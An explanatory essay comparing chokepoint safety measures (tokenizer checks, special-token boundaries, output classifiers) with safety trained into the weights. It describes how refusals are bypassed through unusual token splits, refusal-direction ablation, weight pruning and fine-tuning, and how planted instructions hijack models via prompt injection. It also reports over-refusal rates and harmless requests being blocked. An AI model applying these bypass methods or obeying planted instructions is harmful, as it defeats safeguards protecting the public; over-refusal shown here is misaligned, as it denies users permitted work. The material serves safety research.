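# Safety interventions at narrow points of a language model, compared with interventions spread across its weights

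## How a prompt becomes text, and where it can be intercepted

A large language model is a program that continues text. It produces an answer one small piece at a time, running the same sequence of computations for each piece. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine the result. Developers want the model to answer ordinary questions and decline a small class of dangerous ones, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. One approach, a distributed intervention, changes many weights across the network, usually through further training, so that declining becomes part of how the whole model behaves. The other puts a check or constraint at a chokepoint, a narrow step that everything the model produces must pass through. Large developers use both. How much protection either gives depends on where it sits in the computation and who is trying to get past it.

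### From prompt to next token

Suppose a user enters the prompt "How do I pick a lock?" The network handles only numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into numbered pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. This prompt might become seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The network then looks up an input embedding for each token, which is a list of usually a few thousand numbers.

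The embedding is the starting value of the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token position at a given layer. A large model has dozens of layers, and each one adds something to the hidden state. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form, here in slightly simpler notation:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

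The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and $f_\ell$ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Layers can only add to the running total, so to cancel an earlier layer's contribution, a later layer must add the negative of that contribution.

To choose the next token the model needs just one of these lists: the final hidden state, $h$, at the last position of the text. The unembedding, a matrix that holds one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, turns $h$ into a score for every token, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

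$$\text{logit}_t = h \cdot w_t \qquad\qquad p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

(Real models also rescale $h$ just before this step, which changes nothing in what follows.)

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but a example with three tokens and two dimensions can show the mechanism. "Refuse" stands for a token that opens a refusal, such as "Sorry", and has the vector (1, 0). "Comply" stands for a token that opens an answer, such as "First", and has the vector (0, 1). "Other" is an unrelated token with the vector (-1, 0). If $h$ = (2, 0), the three logits are 2, 0 and -2. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.14, which sum to about 8.52. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the first row below.

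| Final hidden state | refuse | comply | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| (0, 2) | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| (1, 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |

The earlier layers affect the next token only through the final hidden state $h$, which makes $h$ a chokepoint. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this by holding $h$ in place while the rest of the network trains. Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero. Even at (2, 0), where refusal is much more likely, sampling from the softmax probabilities will produce "comply" as the first token about 12 times in 100.

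Fixing the hidden state at an earlier layer does not determine the output if later layers are free to change. Suppose the hidden state just before the last layer is (2, 2), which scores "refuse" and "comply" equally. If the last layer adds (0, -2), the result is (2, 0) and the model most likely refuses. If it adds (-2, 0), the result is (0, 2) and the model most likely complies.

Because the final state is a sum, so is each logit, and researchers can divide a token's score among the components that contributed to it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out this method, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses a version of it. The 2026 paper also cautions about reading the hidden state before the last few layers, because the prediction takes token form only there. A designer can say in advance which direction corresponds to "Sorry" at the end of the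 network, but has to find out by experiment what the directions in the middle represent.

The last step happens outside the network, where a sampler picks one token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the probabilities. The system converts that token to text, appends it to the input and starts again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 passes through the pipeline. On each pass, attention can draw on the hidden states of all earlier positions, as the equations in *From Directions to Cones* (2025) show. Information can therefore move from earlier positions to later ones through the middle layers without going through any final hidden state, although it must go through one to reach the reader.

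Developers can add a safety measure at any of these steps. A classifier can screen the prompt before the model answers. A probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, can monitor the layers. Training can constrain the final hidden state, a modified sampler can block certain tokens, and an output classifier, a separate model that evaluates the generated text, can stop an answer partway. Developers also use several measures in sequence. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes such a sequence in Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. A probe checks the hidden states on every request and passes whatever it flags to a second model, which evaluates the input and output.

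### Whom a chokepoint binds

A chokepoint restricts only people who cannot change it, change what comes after it, or bypass it. Four kinds of people differ in which of these they can do.

The first is a user who sends text through a chat window or a programming interface. The user chooses the prompt and perhaps a sampler setting or two, and the provider runs everything else. Every chokepoint in the pipeline constrains this user unless the provider has left a gap in it, which does happen. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outsiders to attack a Claude model guarded by classifiers on its input and output. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. The classifier had correctly flagged the text, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through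 after the flag.

A customer who fine-tunes through the provider has more influence over the model. Lu and colleagues describe how the customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains a copy of its model on them and hosts the result. The customer never edits the weights directly, but the examples change them, and a few harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers had shown this by 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model whose weights outsiders could not download. Safety measures that exist only in the weights are therefore vulnerable to this customer. The sampler and the output classifier still apply because they stay on the provider's machines. Any constraint that the provider builds into the training procedure also still applies.

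Someone who holds the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model, controls the whole pipeline. They can skip an output classifier or replace the unembedding that follows a fixed final hidden state. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain such people. Only safeguards in the weights come with an open-weight model, and their protection depends on how hard the weights are to alter. Altering them is currently easy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove safeguards.

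The developer can change every part of the system, so a chokepoint doesn't constrain the developer, but it does make it easier to give different customers different safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that pass flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. For Claude Mythos 5, offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards. Refusals trained into the weights would be much harder to lift for one customer and keep for another.

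Writing on outside testing of AI systems usually divides access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as sending queries and observing outputs, with no view of the internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds a grey-box level, with access to some internal values and the ability to fine-tune, and a white-box level, with full access. Those categories suit evaluators, who mostly want to see inside the model. For safeguards, what a person can alter matters more than what they can see. A fine-tuning customer, for example, may change the model's weights without seeing anything inside it.

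The test covers only where an intervention is placed. A classifier that applies to every user of a service can still misclassify text, and measuring how often it does takes experiments.

### The yardsticks

Attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts (inputs meant to get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent) that succeed. Sharma and colleagues found that adding classifiers to a model cut this rate from about 86% to below 5% on attempts they had kept out of training, if every attempt that wasn't refused counts as a success. The rate depends heavily on which attempts are in the set, and results on a fixed set are weak evidence of how well a defence holds up against people who adapt to it.

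Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore also report how many high-risk vulnerabilities hired testers found per thousand queries in live attacks. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The paper's version of the older system had 13 in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand, and the newest system had one in 198,000, or 0.005 per thousand. The lower rate is encouraging, but one vulnerability is thin evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the newest system's rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is above the older system's rate.

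The usual measure for fine-tuned models is the harmful score, which Lu and colleagues define as the percentage of responses that an automated moderation model classes as harmful. They report it alongside accuracy on the customer's own task, because a defence that ruined the training could have a low harmful score but would be useless. A harmful score of 5 is not comparable to an attack success rate of 5%, because the harmful score is measured on a model whose weights have changed, while the attack success rate is measured by giving jailbreak prompts to a model whose weights have not. Lu and colleagues say that their method does not directly address jailbreak prompts.

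Even a low block rate on ordinary traffic can stop many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on Anthropic's live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a block rate of 0.05% for their newest system in December 2025, in a trial that scored live queries in the background. Over a million exchanges, these rates would mean 3,800 more refusals and 500 blocks, respectively. Most of the people affected have probably done nothing wrong, because dangerous requests are rare. If ten requests in a million were dangerous and the newest system caught all ten, 490 of its 500 blocks would still fall on harmless requests.

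Not all of that improvement comes from better design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older type of system with their own threshold settings, it blocked 0.073% of live traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is from 0.073% to 0.05%. Two intermediate designs blocked even less, at 0.036% and 0.038%. Developers can also set the threshold to block more or less. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. A classifier that Anthropic added that month to stop a bypass reported by Amazon researchers also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

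The share of sessions with a block can be much higher than the share of exchanges blocked, because a session can contain many exchanges. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a block, a session of 50 exchanges would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one. An average can also hide differences between users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist was interrupted far more often than a novelist. An update that August cut biology blocks by about 85%. In September, when it released new models, Anthropic also promised some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests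 between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interruptions.

Added compute is the extra processing that a safeguard needs. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues list 3.5% for their newest system, but that is a percentage of the compute used by an older classifier system, not by the guarded model. If the older system used about as much compute as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds a little under 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This estimate is rough because the older system was not identical to the one Sharma and colleagues tested. A distributed intervention usually needs its extra compute during training, and the finished model then takes no more compute to run than before.

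The last measure is the loss on capability tests, which for classifiers depends on how the tester counts a blocked task. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from a company that benchmarks AI models, gives both counts for a successor released in September. When weaker Claude models handled the blocked requests, Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. When those tasks counted as failures, it scored 79.03%. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports a wider gap for the original Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 93.18% with the substitute's answers and 55.56% without them. The loss is concentrated in the subjects that the classifiers screen. Counting blocked tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on the broad Vals Index by only about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%, but lowered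 its score on SRE Bench, where three-quarters of the tasks had set off a safeguard, from 22.90% to 10.69%.

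## The tokenizer and the input embeddings

A provider can place safeguards at the tokenizer or the input embeddings, before the prompt reaches the model's first layer. One of these safeguards requires almost no resources, but most of the others work only if training has prepared the model for them.

### Many splits of one text

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The developer starts with single bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one character) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. To encode a prompt, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so the same text always gets the same split, which researchers call canonical.

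The vocabulary allows many other splits. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "revolution" as an example, with a toy vocabulary of single letters plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The standard split is the whole word as one token, but re-v-ol-ution is also valid, and so are the ten separate letters. Keeping or breaking up each of the three fragments gives eight splits, and the whole word makes nine. A sequence of ten such words would have about 3.5 billion. All of them decode to the same text, but the network receives a different list of embeddings for each.

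Models train almost entirely on the tokenizer's standard splits of text, but they still perform fairly well on other splits. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on randomly split prompts from 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. On some tasks, a different split improved performance. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100-000-0. Grouping them from the right (1-000-000) raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers. Splitting code into single characters raised accuracy from 68.6% to 82.9% on identifying what the code does.

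This tolerance seems to come from instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to answer requests. Given an oddly split question, models without this training often replied on topic but with garbled spelling. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models process the odd splits as misspellings and continue in the same style, whereas an instruction-tuned model doesn't have to match the question's style.

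Non-canonical tokenization harms performance less in English than in many other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran six tasks in 27 languages. When text was split into tokens at random, Llama-3.1-8B lost about 24% of its score on average, Qwen3-8B 11% and Gemma-3-12B 10%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces. The tasks measured accuracy, so they don't show whether refusals are also less stable in those languages.

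### Why the meaning survives and the refusal may not

Safety training also uses only standard splits, and refusals can weaken when a harmful prompt is split differently. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, looked for the cause inside OLMo-2-7B. Using its hidden states under standard splits, they trained a refusal probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and a topic probe to sort harmful prompts into six subjects. They then applied both probes to the same prompts under other splits, including some that a search had selected for weakening refusals.

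| Probe accuracy on harmful prompts | Standard split | Random split | Split selected by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal probe | 100% | 60.3% | 31.7% |
| Topic probe | 76.2% | 57.1% | 58.7% |

The random splits in the table added as many tokens as the selected ones. The selected splits lowered the topic probe's accuracy no more than the random ones did, but they roughly halved the refusal probe's accuracy. Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%, so the topic probe's accuracy shows that a good deal of information about the topic survived.

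The researchers also took 80 selected splits that had produced unsafe answers and added a "refusal direction", a fixed vector pointing from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, to the model's hidden states. The model then refused 78.7% of them, while a random vector of the same size produced no refusals. The part of the network that produces refusals therefore still worked, but the unusual splits had kept the signal from reaching it. Adding the vector doesn't work as a defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. The probe results come from one model and 63 prompts.

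### Defences against non-standard splits

The simplest defence is to accept only text and tokenize it on the server. A service that has to accept token numbers can convert them back into text and tokenize it again. All splits of a text decode to the same string, so only the standard split reaches the network. This takes almost no computing and doesn't change the model's accuracy. Accepting token numbers as sent is risky. Wolf and colleagues got unsafe responses on 22.8% of attempts with random splits, without searching for effective ones. Under this defence, users can no longer choose a split that helps the model, but the provider can still regroup digits for arithmetic.

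Someone who holds the weights can skip the server's tokenizer, so an open-weight model's tolerance of unusual token splits has to be in its weights. Steger and colleagues tried to train this tolerance into a small Llama model by fine-tuning it on word puzzles with randomly split text. A version fine-tuned only on standard splits scored 94.0% on ordinary input, 29.8 percentage points lower on random splits, and 6.1% on the worst splits found by a search. A version trained on random splits scored 69.6% under the same search and about the same as the other version on ordinary input.

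Drawing random splits evenly from all those with a given number of cuts gave more protection than StochasTok, an earlier method that repeatedly cuts one token into two. StochasTok can never produce re-vol-ution if the vocabulary lacks both "revol" and "volution", because its first cut would have to produce one of them. Drawing evenly from all the splits avoids this gap. The experiments covered only question answering, so they don't show whether refusals would survive.

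Wolf and colleagues tested refusals directly, using a method called consistency training. They keep a frozen copy of the model as a reference and train a second copy, the student. The reference receives a prompt in its standard split, $t_0$, and writes an answer $y$. The student receives the same prompt in eight random splits, $t_1$ to $t_8$, and training pushes its predictions along that answer towards the reference's. For split $i$, the mismatch is

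$$d_i = \sum_j \sum_v p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid t_0, y_{<j}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(v \mid t_0, y_{<j})}{p_{\text{student}}(v \mid t_i, y_{<j})}$$

where $j$ runs over the positions in the answer, $y_{<j}$ is the answer up to that position, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the reference starts a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1. If the student's probabilities under one split are 0.8 and 0.2, the mismatch at that position is about 0.04. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, it is about 0.55. Each training step uses the two worst of the eight splits, along with the standard one:

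$$L = \frac{d_0 + d_{\text{worst}} + d_{\text{second worst}}}{3}$$

The $d_0$ term keeps the student's behaviour on ordinary input close to the reference's. Using only the worst splits reduces computation and had no detectable effect on robustness.

The answer always keeps its standard split. The authors prove that splitting only the prompt at random leaves the best possible model the same as under ordinary training, because how a given text is split carries no information about the right answer. If the answer were also split at random, the model would have to predict a random choice. For example, if "revolution" appeared in the training answers in its nine splits equally often, even a perfect model would have a loss of log 9, or about 2.2, on that word, and it would write the word in a non-standard way eight times out of nine. Models that the authors trained with heavily split answers produced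 non-standard tokens at a rate of 42% in one case and 92% in another. When only the prompts were split, the rate stayed below 0.1%.

The table shows how consistency training affected three models. Attack success is the share of 200 harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer after a new search, run against each model, for ways to split the prompts into tokens. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The last column covers safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

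| Model | Attack success | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) | IFEval (points) | Refusal of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% → 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 | 6.5% → 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% → 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 | 6.2% → 16.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.5% → 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 | 6.5% → 5.2% |

After this training, the original refusal probe detected 92.1% of attacked harmful prompts in OLMo, up from 31.7%. The training data had to include harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced attack success only to 31.5%, even though the hidden states for differently split prompts had moved much closer together.

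The losses on the two smaller models are large for protection against one kind of attack, and the protection didn't reliably extend to other kinds. An attack that changes the text of the prompt succeeded more often against the trained OLMo and Gemma models than against the originals (81.6% versus 65.5% for OLMo), but less often against the trained Llama model than against its original. A variant that matches hidden states at the end of the prompt reduced the success of both attacks on all three models, but it also lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 54 points and Llama's MMLU score by 29 points.

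Accepting only text already keeps non-standard token splits out of a hosted model without reducing accuracy, so the reason to add consistency training there is its side benefits, such as tolerance of misspelling. Random spelling errors raised the original OLMo's rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts from zero to 19.5%, while the consistency-trained model's rate stayed at or below 1%. Consistency training protects an open-weight model only weakly, because anyone who can choose the splits can also fine-tune the refusals away.

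### Special tokens as a boundary

Some tokens exist only to mark structure. Chat systems use these special tokens to show where the developer's instructions end and where a user's message or an outside document begins. They matter most for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that a model processes for somebody else. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to award full marks. A filter for harmful content would miss this instruction because it isn't dangerous in itself.

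A marker separates instructions from data only if outsiders can't write it and the model has learned to treat the two differently. Keeping outsiders from writing the marker requires control of a narrow point in the system, while teaching the model to use it requires training, which is an intervention spread across the weights.

Chen and colleagues' system, StruQ, addresses both. A front end puts reserved tokens around the instruction and the data, and repeatedly deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of those tokens until nothing is left to remove. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction planted in the data, some of which included imitation markers. The target answers always responded to the real instruction and ignored any planted one.

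On an undefended Llama-7B, a bare planted instruction succeeded 6% of the time, while injections that imitated the whole template with its real markers succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ reduced both rates to zero and hardly changed the quality of the model's ordinary answers. It was less effective against attacks that a program had optimised against the model. It cut the success rate of one such attack from 97% to 9%, but that of another, which needs access to the model's internals, only from 97% to 58%.

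The first condition can fail in software outside the model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines the code that assembles prompts, which determines whether markers typed by an outsider reach the model intact. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) re-tested StruQ and a successor, SecAlign, and found that filtering out the exact markers does not remove every look-alike.

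The second condition can fail in a less obvious way. *SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that answers the real instruction over the one that answers the planted instruction, and it reported little loss of usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B and found that its success rate on AgentDojo, a test of tool use, fell from 59.8% to 6.2% with no attack present. SecAlign had always placed its training injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to go by an instruction's position and relied too little on the markers. It ignored the last instruction wherever it came from, even when it was the user's request, and often returned nothing.

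Meta-SecAlign places about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data instead, and takes its example responses from the model's own earlier output. Task success on AgentDojo rose to 84.5%, and the success rate of injections fell from 14.7% without the defence to 1.9% with it. The gain in task success was particular to Llama-3.3-70B, which had been getting stuck on tool calls for reasons Chen and colleagues could not establish. Three other models lost one or two points. An optimised attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% without the defence, and Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved.

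Their method also assumes that the application labels outside material correctly and that the software keeps it inside its label. Where the outside data sits in the prompt may matter even for an undefended model. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that injections on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 99.0% of the time when the data was in the user's turn. In the Meta-SecAlign team's tests, where the data had its own turn, the success rate was 68.3%. *Semantic Overlays* attributes the difference to a forged boundary being more plausible inside a user's turn, which seems likely, although the two figures come from different test set-ups.

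*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that customers who use a closed model through an interface may be unable to adopt any of this themselves, because it requires changing the interface and retraining the model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) proposes a smaller addition, a few special tokens with their own embeddings. It assumes that an attacker may know those embeddings but can't change them.

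### Adjusting the input embeddings

A provider can also change the embeddings of the prompt. A token's embedding is a point in a space with a thousand or more dimensions, usually far from any other token's embedding. A small shift therefore changes the network's input without changing which token the embedding is closest to. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, use such shifts to steer a model away from harmful answers without changing its weights.

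The model first answers the prompt as usual, and OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer for 13 kinds of harm. The highest score, between 0 and 1, is the number to reduce. If it is below 0.1, nothing more happens. Otherwise the method needs to know which way to move the embeddings, but the moderation service returns only scores and no gradient. The method estimates a direction by trial. It adds small random shifts $U_i$ to the embeddings $X$, generates an answer for each, and compares the scores:

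$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X + \mu U_i) - \Phi(X)}{\mu} \, U_i$$

Here $\Phi$ is the harm score of the resulting answer, $\mu$ sets the size of the shifts and $N$ is their number. Suppose the original answer scores 0.6. If one shift raises the score to 0.7 and another lowers it to 0.4, the next step moves away from the first and twice as strongly towards the second. The method takes a step of fixed length against $g$, keeps the result close in direction to the original embeddings, and repeats until the score drops below 0.1, up to ten times. Eight shifts per step were enough in the experiments.

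Saglam and Kalogerias tested five models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts and 400 direct harmful requests. The table shows how many prompts got answers that the moderation service flagged, before and after the adjustment, and how long the adjustment took on average for the jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts flagged | Direct requests flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 12.1 |
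| Qwen3-14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 | 12.2 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3-1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 | 21.1 |

On Llama, the best of three rival methods still left 85 of the jailbreak prompts flagged. But the zeros are less impressive than they look, because the same service guides the search and grades the result. If the service misses a harmful answer, the method doesn't correct it and the test counts it as a success. A provider could also bring the count to zero without any search by using the service to block flagged answers. With adjusted embeddings, the user still gets a reply, which may be a refusal or a harmless answer. The check on 210 harmless but oddly worded prompts also relied on moderation scores. These did not rise, but they are weak evidence of how useful the replies were.

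The method also depends on the safety training already in the weights. Llama needed about one step per prompt and the larger Qwen3 about two, while Gemma needed nearly six and often failed. The paper suggests that Gemma's safety training may be too limited for any nearby embedding to lead to a harmless answer, or that its smaller embeddings leave too little room to search. It describes the method as amplifying existing safety training, which the method can't fully replace. The method also needs direct access to the embeddings, so customers of a closed model can't add it. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

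## Where safety training sits in the weights

Several of the defences at the input work only because the model has already learned to refuse harmful requests, mostly through fine-tuning. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with answers, then adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. This training changes almost every weight, but the refusals can depend on a small part of the network.

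### How refusal training changes the weights

Take the three-token vocabulary from earlier, and suppose that a harmful prompt leads to the final hidden state (1, 1), which scores "refuse" and "comply" equally. If the training example starts with "refuse", the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is $L = -\log p_{\text{refuse}}$. The change in $h$ that reduces this loss fastest is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = w_{\text{refuse}} - \sum_t p_t w_t$$

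The sum is the average of the token vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Here it is about (0.40, 0.47), so the change is (1, 0) - (0.40, 0.47) = (0.60, -0.47), which points towards "refuse" and away from "comply".

The final hidden state is the sum of the input embedding and every layer's contribution, so the same push applies directly to each of those contributions. Early layers also affect the loss indirectly, through the later layers that use their output. Training calculates how the loss depends on each weight $\theta_i$ and moves the weight a small step, of size $\eta$, the other way:

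$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Nothing in this rule requires refusal to be spread evenly across the weights. The updates shrink once refusals are likely enough, and training can reach that point by strengthening something the model already had. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites early evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of the relevant mechanisms in a network unchanged. In one of the cited studies, Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then found that rescaling a small number of weights undid the change.

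### One direction or several

The main result of Arditi and colleagues was that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on one direction in the hidden states. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states for each group, and took the difference:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

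Adding $r$ to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing $r$ made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Removing it from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing.

Removing the direction hardly changed capabilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. It fell more on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 61.8% to 59.5%. TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

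Even in these experiments, something besides the one direction could evidently still support refusal. After the direction was removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt. This doesn't protect against someone who runs the model themselves, since they also control the system prompt. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger".

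Later work found more structure. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of by comparing averages. To qualify, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as more of it was added, and removing it had to stop refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. Many directions met both conditions, and they formed cones. A cone contains every combination

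$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

of some basic directions $b_i$, apart from zero. With the two basic directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, (0.6, 0.8) is also in the cone, but (0.6, -0.8) is not. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though more of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models seemed to support more dimensions, perhaps because their hidden states have more room.

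Several refusal directions could still act through a single mechanism. Even two directions at right angles to each other were not independent, because removing one in the early layers weakened the other in later ones. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They found several directions that passed, and in a small Gemma model, removing more of them together weakened refusal further. This is decent evidence for more than one mechanism, although the search aimed for the same target responses every time.

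In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal, including crime, hate speech, requests too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions were clearly distinct, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and refusals of harmless prompts rose along with refusals of harmful ones. The directions differed in their effect on the style of the refusal, which might cite a policy or ask for missing information.

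Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30–50% of the time in categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories suppressed refusals in every category. So "a single direction" is too simple a description of refusal inside the network, but it describes fairly well how easily an intervention can turn refusals up or down.

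Recognising harm also seems separate from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) located a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction in the template tokens after it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises the result as showing that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that, with unusual token splits, the mechanism for refusing still worked but the signal didn't reach it.

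### How few weights carry refusal

Directions describe hidden states, which the weights produce. Karamat and Chamon (2026), in *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, looked for the weights responsible for refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They ranked weights by their importance for refusals and for ordinary answers, then tested the model after removing those that mattered mainly for refusals. The intact model scored 52.2% on a short set of general benchmarks.

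| Share of all weights removed | Harmful prompts with no refusal | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |
| 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |

Removing 0.19% of the model's seven billion weights, or about 13 million, stopped it from refusing about half of the 100 harmful prompts and barely reduced its accuracy. Stopping refusals on 91% of the prompts required removing roughly 15 times as many weights and lowered accuracy by five points, so some of the weights that support refusal also support ordinary answers.

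The test behind the 53% figure counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as a success, whether or not it contained anything harmful. Karamat and Chamon didn't compare the weights they selected with an equal number chosen at random, so their result doesn't show how much of the effect was specific to safety.

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, studied six models with four to eight billion parameters. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "bomb" in one prompt and "model" in the other, to identify three kinds of component. Detection heads are parts of the attention mechanism that attend more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. Refusal heads write a refusal signal into the hidden states as the model answers. Safety neurons, in the feed-forward networks, strengthen that signal. Switching off detection heads or safety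 neurons sharply reduced the activity of the refusal heads, while switching off the same number of random components barely affected it.

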